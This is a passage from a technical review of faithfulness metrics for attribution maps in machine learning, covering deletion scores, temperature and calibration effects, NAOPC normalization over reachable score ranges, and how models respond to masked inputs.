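| Probabilities, area divided by random order's | 0.863 | 0.889 | $T=1$ |
| Margins rescaled by both endpoints | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | neither |

A linear rescaling removes only linear differences in output. If one model's output is $a$ times the other's plus $b$ on every altered input, with $a$ positive, then rescaling each model's curve by both of its endpoints makes the curves identical. Subtracting a random-order score removes $b$ but not $a$, and dividing by that score removes $a$ only if $b$ is zero. Temperature multiplies the margin by a constant, so rescaling by both endpoints removes its effect on margins but not on probabilities, which it changes nonlinearly.

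Ordinary correlation also changes with the model's confidence. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposes correlating the drop in class score at each step with the attribution of the pixels removed, so that the test uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Suppose the map in the example gives the four groups of features the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, equal to the drops in margin. The correlation between these values and the drops in probability is 0.43 at $T=1$ and 0.93 at $T=2$. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem in IDSDS by correlating ranks.

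An evaluator can also avoid probabilities by recording only whether the prediction changes. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions. They tracked accuracy over 5,000 images as pixels were removed or restored, and normalized the curves by those for a random order. Temperature does not affect accuracy, so the differences they found between models can't come from temperature. It does not affect the infidelity scores of Zafar and colleagues either, yet those scores still varied between models under random orders, so models must differ in other ways that affect the scores. But accuracy misses any change in output too small to change the prediction. It also introduces its own difference in scale, since the three *EvalAttAI* networks started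 from accuracies of 84%, 70% and 68%.

### What logits leave out

If margins solve the temperature problem, one might expect raw logits to solve it as well. For temperature alone they do, after rescaling by both endpoints. But a single logit has a different defect, which Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe. Add the same quantity $t$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

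$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The quantity $t$ can depend on the input, so two networks can give identical probabilities for every image while their logits change quite differently as pixels are removed. Ordinary training compares only the probabilities with the labels, so it does not directly favor either network.

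*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network to add the same term to every logit. The term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities stay the same, and so do Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from them, but heatmaps computed from the logits become badly distorted. A deletion curve of logits would also include the added term, and might even give the distorted map a good score, since the corner does affect the logit.

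This trick doesn't affect the margin, because $t$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. With more than two classes, the evaluator has to choose which class to compare with the target. The runner-up on the intact image is a natural choice, but the margin between "cow" and "sheep" won't show whether "grass" now scores higher than both. The log-odds of the target against all other classes would reflect that change. $t$ cancels there too, but temperature no longer changes the result by a constant factor, so rescaling is only approximately right.

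Scores based on logits or margins also don't show whether the decision changed. In the two-class model at $T=1$, a fall in margin from 12 to 8 counts as much as a fall from 2 to −2. The first hardly affects the probability, which stays above 0.999, while the second takes it from 0.88 to 0.12 and reverses the prediction. The second matters more to a lender who must explain a refusal. Margin scores measure changes in the evidence inside the model, and probability scores measure changes in its stated confidence. Both are reasonable ways to assess faithfulness, but only margin scores are independent of temperature.

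The evaluator must also decide which output the attribution map should explain, and this need not be the output that the curve tracks. Lerma and Lucas derive the gradient of the probability from the gradients of the logits. At $T=1$ it is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big)$$

When scores come from the gradient of the class probability $p_c$, a feature that raises every logit equally gets zero, which is correct for explaining why the model chose this class over the others. But when $p_c$ is close to 1, the gradient nearly vanishes, because the gradient of the class's logit almost equals the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients that is subtracted from it. Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities in general, and logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

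Hesse and colleagues compared explaining the logit with explaining the probability on a ResNet50, and found that explaining the probability lowered IDSDS for almost every method. This is weaker evidence for logits than it seems, because IDSDS compares attributions with drops in the *logit* even when the map explains the probability. The evaluator should use the same output for both the map and the curve, and for every model.

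### Choosing images by confidence

An evaluator can also select images on which the models are about equally confident, instead of correcting the curves. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) did this in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* for a family of image classifiers whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single matrix, which also serves as a built-in explanation. Because confidence affects the scores, they computed them on the 250 images that were classified correctly with the most confidence.

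Hesse and colleagues object that these 250 images may not represent the rest of ImageNet's validation set. The images make up 0.5% of the set's 50,000 and are presumably easy, with large, typical objects on plain backgrounds. A model's attribution maps could be faithful for such images but unfaithful for ambiguous ones, where people most want an explanation.

Selecting inputs by confidence also does not remove the effect of temperature, because the sigmoid is so flat near the top of its range that very different margins give nearly the same confidence. For example, a two-class model's margin might fall through 12, 6, 3, 0 and 0 during deletion, while the margin of a copy at $T=1.5$ falls through 8, 4, 2, 0 and 0. Both start with confidence above 0.999, so a confidence filter would treat them as equal, but their deletion scores are 0.800 and 0.778.

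When Böhle and colleagues plotted results for several models together, they also divided each method's score by the score of the same model's built-in explanation. The built-in explanation therefore gets exactly 1 on every model, so the divided scores show how far other methods fall short of it but not which model is explained best. On average, the built-in explanation beat the next best method by a factor of about two.

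Matching cases by confidence is less drastic than keeping only the most confident ones. Florez-Zela sorted detections into five bins by the detector's initial output and compared the two sets of footage within each bin. In the three middle bins, deletion scores on one set were still higher (worse) by 0.034 to 0.048. The average gap before matching was about 0.048, so differences in initial confidence don't account for most of it. Dividing by the initial output was less reliable because that output was sometimes close to zero, which magnified small fluctuations.

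The same procedure of matching images by confidence could compare two models, but the matched images would not be equally typical of both. A model at $T=2$ needs a margin twice as large to reach the same probability as its copy at $T=1$, so the procedure would pair images that are easy for the $T=2$ model with images that are moderately difficult for the $T=1$ model. If the evaluator requires the same images for both models, few will qualify, and they will be unusual for at least one model.

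### Calibrating models before explaining them

One could also calibrate every model before comparing them. Scafarto and colleagues ran the deletion test on maps from four methods before and after calibration, using five combinations of network and dataset. Scores barely changed for vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients. They improved for RISE and for Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest smooth mask that makes the class probability collapse. The share of images on which a map beat a random order rose in every case but one. Scafarto and colleagues suggest that a model's interpretability may itself depend on its calibration.

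Some of the improvement under Meaningful Perturbation may come from a better-tuned method rather than a more interpretable model. The method searches for a mask that minimizes the sum of the class probability and penalties on the mask's size and roughness. Making the model less confident changes the weight of the probability relative to the penalties, much as adjusting the penalties would. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune the penalties, and they note that the method is prone to artefacts without tuning.

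They also varied the temperature for two networks and found that Meaningful Perturbation's deletion area was lowest where the network was calibrated and higher on either side. Changing the temperature alone can produce a U-shaped curve. In the worked example, the area divided by its starting value goes from 0.778 to 0.726, 0.722 and 0.787 as $T$ doubles from 0.5 to 4, although the removal order never changes. This doesn't explain why the lowest point fell at the calibrated temperature in both networks, which is the stronger part of their evidence.

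*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) questions whether ordinary calibration suits explanation methods, because engineers fit the temperature on intact inputs, whereas these methods run the model on altered ones. Decker and colleagues measured calibration error with different amounts of the image blacked out. Temperature scaling raised the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306 on a vision transformer but lowered it from 0.418 to 0.181 on a ResNet50. A standard calibration step can therefore improve calibration on altered inputs for one model in a comparison and worsen it for another.

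ReCalX instead fits a separate temperature for each level of damage, which reduced the worst error to about 0.01 on both networks. The explanation maps also changed less when the input changed slightly, and they better identified the features that matter for accuracy. On an electricity price dataset, retraining the model without the three features ranked highest after recalibration increased its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. However, retraining shows which features carry information about the correct answer, and the original model may not have relied on those features.

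ReCalX can change the shape of a model's deletion curve as well as its scale, which complicates comparisons between models. It uses a separate temperature for each level of damage, so a point on the curve can have a higher margin than another point but a lower probability. This can't happen when the whole curve uses a single temperature. The resulting score applies to the recalibrated model, which is fine if that is the model people will use.

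A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so two calibrated models with different accuracies would still differ in confidence. Nourelahi and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet50 that is right on 76% of ImageNet images and a version trained on misleading images that is right on 56%. After perfect calibration, their average confidences would be 0.76 and 0.56, and the less accurate model would still tend to have the lower deletion curve.

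## How the number of features a model uses limits its scores

Matching two models' confidence doesn't make their scores comparable. Even if two models give the same output with all features present and the same output with all features removed, and both have perfect attribution maps, one can score much better than the other. Edin and colleagues show this with four models small enough to check by hand. Each model takes four features, which are present (1) or absent (0), and outputs 1 when all four are present and 0 when none are.

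### Two linear models with perfect maps

Two of the models are weighted sums:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

In a sum like this, a feature's contribution is simply its weight, so the true attribution maps are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for $f_1$ and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for $f_2$. Averaging the drops in output gives the comprehensiveness (largest contributions removed first) and the sufficiency (smallest first):

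| Features removed | $f_1$, largest first | $f_2$, largest first | $f_1$, smallest first | $f_2$, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so $f_2$ scores better on both, even though both maps are correct. This is because one feature contributes 70% of $f_2$'s output, and that feature is removed first. Even a faulty map of $f_2$ can score better than the perfect map of $f_1$. For example, a map of $f_2$ that ranks $x_4$ above $x_3$ gives drops of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775.

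The corrections for confidence don't help here. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which scores explanations of models that reason about images and text, rescales each curve between the outputs for the intact and the fully altered input. The curves of $f_1$ and $f_2$ already run from 1 to 0, so rescaling doesn't change them. Subtracting the random-order score doesn't work either, because a random order averages 0.625 on both models, which leaves gains of 0.125 for $f_1$ and 0.275 for $f_2$.

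The dependence on the number of features is easy to write down for a simple case. Suppose a model has $N$ features, draws equally on $k$ of them, ignores the rest, and loses $D$ of its output when all of them are gone. Its highest and lowest possible AOPC are

$$D\left(1-\frac{k-1}{2N}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad D\,\frac{k+1}{2N}.$$

With ten features and $D=1$, scores can run from 0.10 to 1.00 if the model uses one feature, and from 0.30 to 0.80 if it uses five. If it uses all ten equally, every order scores 0.55, so the map does not affect the score. In a text of 100 words, a model that uses five of them can score anything from 0.03 to 0.98, which is nearly the full scale. Edin and colleagues suspect that this is why their correction changed results more on short texts. In a long text, most removals have no effect for any model, which reduces the differences between models' score ranges.

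They expect the same bias in scores that count how many features must be removed before the prediction changes, such as the infidelity score of Zafar and colleagues, because removing fewer features is enough to change the prediction of a model that relies on fewer of them.

### Features that interact

The other two models combine their features in pairs. One uses OR ($\lor$), which gives 1 if at least one member of the pair is present, and the other uses AND ($\land$), which gives 1 only if both are:

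$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

Weights no longer settle what the true map is, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 removal orders on each model and kept the highest and lowest AOPC. These orders reach the limits:

| Model | Limit | Removal order | Drops | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | highest | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 2.4 | 0.600 |
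| OR | lowest | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 0 + 0 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 | 0.325 |
| AND | highest | $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.7 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.7 | 0.925 |
| AND | lowest | $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.6 | 0.650 |

Removing the first member of a pair has no effect in the OR model, because the other member still supplies the pair's contribution, but in the AND model it eliminates that contribution entirely. Even the worst possible map of the AND model therefore gets a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than the best possible map of the OR model (0.60). On sufficiency the order reverses, and every map of the AND model scores worse than the worst map of the OR model. Comparing the raw scores of these two models would therefore provide no information about the attribution method.

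### Rescaling to the reachable range

The reachable range of a model on an input runs from the lowest to the highest AOPC that any removal order can give. Edin and colleagues' normalized AOPC, or NAOPC, expresses a score as a position within that range:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(The equation printed in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. Their algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as here.)

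The perfect maps of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The faulty map of $f_2$, which beat the perfect map of $f_1$ on the raw score, gets (0.775 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77.

For a single input, the limits are the same for every attribution method, so NAOPC can't change the methods' ranking. Over a whole dataset, it can change their ranking slightly, because dividing by each input's range gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. If the range is only 0.02 wide, a trivial difference between two feature orderings becomes a large difference in NAOPC. If a model uses all its features equally, the formula divides zero by zero.

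### Searching for the limits

With $N$ features there are $N!$ removal orders, which is 24 for four features but 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues therefore ran the exhaustive search only on texts of up to twelve words. The exact limits can be found with $2^N$ model calls rather than the $N!$ they estimate, because the model's output depends on which features are missing and not on the order in which they were removed. For twelve features, that is 4,096 calls. An evaluator can store those outputs and, for each set of missing features, keep only the best running total of any order that leads to it. This would make exact limits practical for perhaps twenty features, where $2^N$ is about a million, but not for a full review.

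For longer texts they use beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ most promising beginnings:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend every order in the beam by each feature it doesn't yet contain, run the model on each altered input, and add the drop in output to that order's running total.
3. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
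4. Repeat until the orders contain every feature, then divide the best total by $N$.

A second run that keeps the lowest totals finds the lower limit. Together the two runs take about $BN^2$ model calls. For a BERT model with 110 million parameters, with a beam of 5 on an A100 GPU, the search took about a minute for a 100-token text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. The evaluator has to repeat the search for every model and input but can reuse the limits for every attribution method.

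The idea comes from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, who had a different purpose. They asked why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, anyone should use a method such as LIME instead of searching for the order that scores best. On sentences from film reviews, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 with a beam of 100, against 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for a random order. A beam of one reached 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's time. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), one of the eleven studies whose comparisons Edin and colleagues question, also searches for explanations that optimize the two measures.

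Anyone who uses a feature order found by search as the explanation can no longer compare models this way, because an order that defines the upper limit has an NAOPC of 1 on every model by construction.

Beam search can miss the true limits, which makes the range too narrow. In the OR model, every first removal gives a drop of zero, so a beam of one picks arbitrarily. If it picks $x_3$, the best next step is $x_4$, and the search ends with an upper limit of 0.4 when the true one is 0.6. Edin and colleagues choose the beam size by doubling it until the limits stay the same for two rounds in a row. A beam of 5 was enough on four of their five datasets, and on the short texts it gave nearly the same rankings as the exhaustive search. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, they needed a beam of 1,000, although the texts are short. They speculate that some words there matter only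 when they are removed together, as in the OR model. For a typical item of 37 words, a beam of 1,000 takes about 1.4 million model calls, slightly more than a 512-token text takes with a beam of 5.

### What happened to real rankings

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public text classifiers, each based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 and trained on one of five datasets. Three of the datasets are for sentiment classification: Yelp (reviews of businesses), IMDB (film reviews) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews). The other two are AG-News and SNLI. The task in SNLI is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers scored eight attribution methods on these models. Three use gradients, three alter the input, one uses the attention weights of the last layer, and one, DecompX, traces each token's contribution through every component of the transformer.

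The range of scores a model could reach differed widely between models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit for comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The contrast is greater than in most published comparisons, though, because only BERT was trained on Yelp reviews.

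The number of features a model uses can't by itself explain a limit of 0.3. In any model that adds up separate contributions, masking words in a random order gives an average score slightly more than half of the total drop $D$, and the best order scores at least as high. So either RoBERTa's output fell by less than 0.6 on average even with every word masked, or its words' contributions overlap much as they do in the OR model.

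Edin and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much normalization changed the rankings. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so a value of 1 means that normalization did not change the ranking.

| Test data | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
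|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Model rankings mostly changed more than method rankings did. On SNLI, however, the sufficiency ranking of the models did not change at all, so Edin and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they call it consistent across all datasets.

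The size of the effect also varies by dataset and metric. On the three sentiment datasets, normalization reversed the order of only 4 to 7% of model pairs on comprehensiveness, but 14 to 29% on sufficiency. On AG-News, it reversed more than a third of the pairs on comprehensiveness. But only three of the models were trained on AG-News, and with three models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33. The low correlation of 0.25 is therefore good evidence that rankings can change, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

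Based on these results, Edin and colleagues say that the eleven earlier studies that compared models by raw AOPC may need re-evaluation. Those studies tested training strategies, self-explaining models or explanation methods in new settings. The results don't show that any of these studies reached a wrong conclusion. A sufficiency result seems more at risk than a comprehensiveness result on long reviews. A claim that a training technique improved faithfulness also seems more at risk if the technique taught the model to ignore most words, since that alone would raise the raw score.

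Researchers still compare models by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of their explanations, and scores LIME and SHAP on both measures over the top 10 to 50% of tokens. Removing layers could plausibly change how many tokens a model relies on, so it would help to know the range of scores each model can reach before and after the removal.

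### What normalization leaves in

NAOPC is a linear rescaling, so it removes only linear differences between models and leaves some of the effect of temperature on probabilities. In the earlier temperature example, a map that swaps the top two groups of features has an NAOPC of 0.90 at $T=1$ and 0.85 at $T=2$.

Normalization also doesn't remove the effect of interactions between features, which is more surprising because the OR and AND models are part of the argument for NAOPC. Averaged over all 24 orders, the raw AOPC is 0.417 on the OR model and 0.833 on the AND model. The range is 0.275 wide on both models, so the normalized averages are 0.33 and 0.67. A map of random numbers would therefore still look twice as faithful on the AND model.

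Informative maps have a related problem. Exact SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over all orders, gives the two models identical maps, with 0.35 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.15 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The normalized comprehensiveness of this map is 1.00 on the OR model and 0.73 on the AND model. To reach 1.00 on the AND model, a map would have to rank $x_2$ below $x_3$ while keeping $x_1$ at the top, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles in the model. No method that treats identical features alike can produce that order. Moving the zero point from the lowest score to the random-order score would give random maps zero on both models, but it would widen the gap between the two SHAP maps to 1.00 against 0.18. It seems more sensible to report the normalized random-order score next to the NAOPC, which takes little extra computation once the limits are known and shows when two models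 differ in this way.

NAOPC also can't correct for a model that responds erratically to missing words. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were about equal, which would mean that removing the top-ranked words first did hardly more damage than removing them last. Edin and colleagues suspect that the end-of-text token, which they substituted for removed words, disrupts GPT-2 whichever word it replaces.

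Large differences between models remain after normalization. On Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB, and every other method also scored substantially higher on BERT. Edin and colleagues hypothesize that most attribution methods assume that features act independently, and that this assumption fits RoBERTa less well. This is a reasonable guess, and they say it needs further work on the models' internals. The toy models suggest another possible explanation. If RoBERTa's words overlap as in the OR model, which would also fit its low upper limit, even a random order would get a low NAOPC on it. The comparison also uses only one trained model of each type, so it can't show that the two architectures differ in general.

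### Limits for images

Searching for the limits is impractical when the features are pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 features, so a beam search of width one would need about 2.5 billion model calls. Researchers who search over images divide them into regions instead. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 regions. A greedy search, which always adds the region with the largest immediate gain, then takes about 4,080 model calls.

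Their results show that greedy orders score below the limit, by amounts that differ between models. Starting the search from a well-chosen set of regions raised the insertion score on correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868 for one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and from 0.668 to 0.704 for another version, but only from 0.841 to 0.848 for an ordinary ResNet-101. If an evaluator had used the greedy scores as upper limits, the error would have been about five times as large for the second CLIP model as for ResNet-101. This would distort a comparison much more than an error that was the same for every model.

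Other researchers train a network to produce good removal orders directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sorting step with a smooth approximation, so that the network that produces the map can be trained with gradients of the deletion and insertion scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents a method called Ra-NEM. Because the insertion score is an average over the number of pixels shown, Ra-NEM picks that number at random at each training step, shows the model that many top-ranked pixels, and adjusts the map to raise the probability of the predicted class. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per model, after which each map takes a few milliseconds to produce.

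Orders like these might serve as estimates of the upper limit for images. This is an inference from the published scores, since both groups built their methods to explain models and not to normalize scores. Møller and colleagues report the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better:

| Model | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM | Integrated Gradients as a share of the best of the three |
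|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.506 | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.607 | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.332 | 0.253 | 0.468 | 71% |
| VGG16 | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.395 | 59% |

Integrated Gradients is more faithful on ResNet50 than on ConvNeXt by raw score, but less faithful by its share of the best score found. The choice of measure could therefore matter as much for images as for text, but these shares are too crude to settle any comparison. RISE beats Ra-NEM by a wide margin on VGG16, so Ra-NEM's orders clearly don't reach the upper limit there, and they may not be close to it on the other models. Schinagl and colleagues raised the insertion score of their own maps from 0.611 to 0.649 with just three further optimization steps on each image. Every share in the table is therefore probably too high, by an amount that differs between models. A proper NAOPC would also need the lower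 limit, which one could presumably estimate by training for the worst order.

Optimization can also exploit a model's weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network that ranks single pixels can learn to use fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the particular architecture, which is partly why they rank regions during training. An upper limit found this way would be a real maximum, but it would reflect how easily the model breaks rather than what it normally relies on. Fragile models would get a higher limit and therefore a lower normalized score.

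Zhou and Shah tested for this problem in text by adding random noise to the ranks. If an order scored well only because of quirks in particular half-deleted sentences, the noise should sharply lower its score. The searched order's score fell slightly faster than the others', but it was still the best on comprehensiveness at the highest noise level. This is reassuring, but it covers only one RoBERTa model with words as features, and pixels offer far more room for this kind of exploitation.

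The safest option for images may be to make the features coarse enough that the evaluator can compute the limits exactly. Dividing each photograph into sixteen regions gives 65,536 distinct altered versions of it, which takes a lot of computation but is possible for a sample of a few hundred photographs. The evaluator would have to score the attribution maps on the same sixteen regions, and so would learn nothing about finer detail.

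### Whether using few features should count

Reliance on few features is arguably what people want from an explainable model, rather than a nuisance to remove from the score. A lender can give a rejected applicant only a handful of reasons. If four factors account for nearly all of the refusal, listing them explains it almost completely. If forty factors contribute equally, listing four leaves out most of the decision, even when the attributions are perfect. The raw comprehensiveness of the top four factors measures this difference, which NAOPC is designed to remove.

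Edin and colleagues would measure reliance on few features separately, using entropy. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total attribution, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and $2^H$ can be read as an effective number of features. This number is 3.6 for $f_1$ and 2.2 for $f_2$. But entropy describes the attribution map rather than the model, so an unfaithful method that puts all its attribution on one word would make any model seem to rely on only one feature.

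A measure based on the model's output avoids this. It is the share of the input that must be removed, in the best order any search has found, before the prediction changes. Møller and colleagues report that with orders from Ra-NEM, the prediction changes after 17% of the image is removed for ResNet50 and 21% for ConvNeXt. With orders from RISE, a weaker method, the figures are 24% and 44%, so relying on RISE would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models.

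## How models respond to inputs with parts removed

Every score described so far depends on a model's outputs for inputs with parts removed, such as photographs with black squares or reviews with half the words masked. Ordinary training includes few inputs like these, so it does little to determine how a model responds to them. Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data out-of-distribution.

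When a model's output falls during deletion, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding to a strange input. The deletion curve doesn't separate these causes. This makes it hard to compare models, because some respond to strange inputs much more than others.

### Two curves from the same evidence

Suppose two image classifiers rely on the same five regions of a photograph, which contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to an output of 0.90. Removing a region from Model A's input lowers its output by exactly that region's contribution. Model B uses the regions in the same way, but each removal also halves its output.

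| Regions removed | A, correct order | B, correct order | B, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Deletion score** | **0.32** | **0.17** | **0.23** |

A's curve falls steadily as parts of the input are removed, while B's drops sharply at the first removal. A lower deletion score is better, so A's correct map scores worse than B's worst possible map. A does better on the insertion score, where its correct map gets 0.58 and B's gets 0.23.

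Rescaling to the reachable range would fix the comparison in this example. B's extra loss depends only on the number of gaps, so the correct order is still the best one for B and gets an NAOPC of 1 on both models. But real models also respond to the position and shape of the gaps, which rescaling can't correct for.

### BERT and RoBERTa on masked comments

Crothers and colleagues showed how large these differences can be between ordinary text classifiers. They took public BERT and RoBERTa models for four datasets and ranked the tokens with Integrated Gradients. They then measured fidelity, which is 100 minus the infidelity score of Zafar and colleagues. Fidelity is the average percentage of tokens still intact when overwriting tokens with the unknown-word token changes the predicted class, so higher is better. A text whose prediction never changes counts as fully masked and scores zero.

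| Dataset | F1: BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT / RoBERTa | Prediction never changes: BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

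F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for classes of unequal size. BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's.

On the Wikipedia data, RoBERTa's prediction rarely changes as tokens are masked, but when it does, it changes much sooner than BERT's. RoBERTa has a fidelity of 11.8, although only 14% of its predictions ever change. Crothers and colleagues write that 88.2% of the tokens must be masked on average to change its prediction, but this average counts every unchanged text as 100%. The predictions that did change must therefore have changed after about 16% of the tokens were masked, on average. The same calculation gives 67% for BERT.

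The likely reason is how each model labels a comment once every word is masked. A fully masked comment carries no information except its length, so a classifier falls back on some default class, and its prediction must change by the end for every comment it first put in the other class. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are inoffensive. RoBERTa's default is evidently "not toxic", since 86% of its predictions never change. BERT's default is probably "toxic", which would change its prediction for every comment it had labelled inoffensive, and the 9% that never change would be the toxic ones. If so, most of the gap in fidelity comes from how the two models label a row of unknown-word tokens.

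RoBERTa's steadiness on inoffensive comments lowers its score, but Crothers and colleagues consider this kind of robustness desirable. They compare masking to an adversarial attack, which changes an input slightly to cause an error. In one news item, masking "vote" changed BERT's prediction from world news to business news, and so did an attack that replaced "vote" with "election".

This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a strength of the model. It is a weaker objection to using the score to test faithfulness, because a faithful map should reflect the model's mistakes too. If removing certain words makes BERT classify a comment as toxic, its output depends on those words, even if that classification is wrong.

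The same paper also suggests that models' responses to masked text are partly arbitrary. For the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words", the probability of positive sentiment fell from 99% to 72% as the three top-ranked words were masked. It then rose to 86% when "The" was masked too, and to 95% when "and" was masked as well. Neither word expresses any sentiment, so lost evidence can hardly explain the rise.

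Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of masked and intact texts. In short film reviews, masking just two important tokens moved the representations far from those of ordinary reviews. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which may help explain why RoBERTa's predictions changed so rarely. But a representation should move when important words are masked, so distance alone doesn't show that the resulting prediction is arbitrary.

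### Black squares in photographs

The difference between architectures can be even more visible with images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs and compared how a ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, responded. The ResNet needs a complete grid of pixels, so they blacked the squares out. A vision transformer turns each square into a token, so they could drop the tokens for the removed squares and let the model process the rest.

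As more squares turned black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient regions were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives several more examples of images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking but vision transformers classify correctly after token removal.

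The bias can make a faithfulness test useless. Jain and colleagues used LIME to rank the squares, removed the top ones, and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They tested each network with its own maps, maps from a copy trained from another seed, maps from the other architecture, and random maps. On the ResNet, removing the top squares changed predictions at roughly the same rate whichever maps they used. On ViT-S, the model's own maps changed the most predictions, followed by the maps from its copy.

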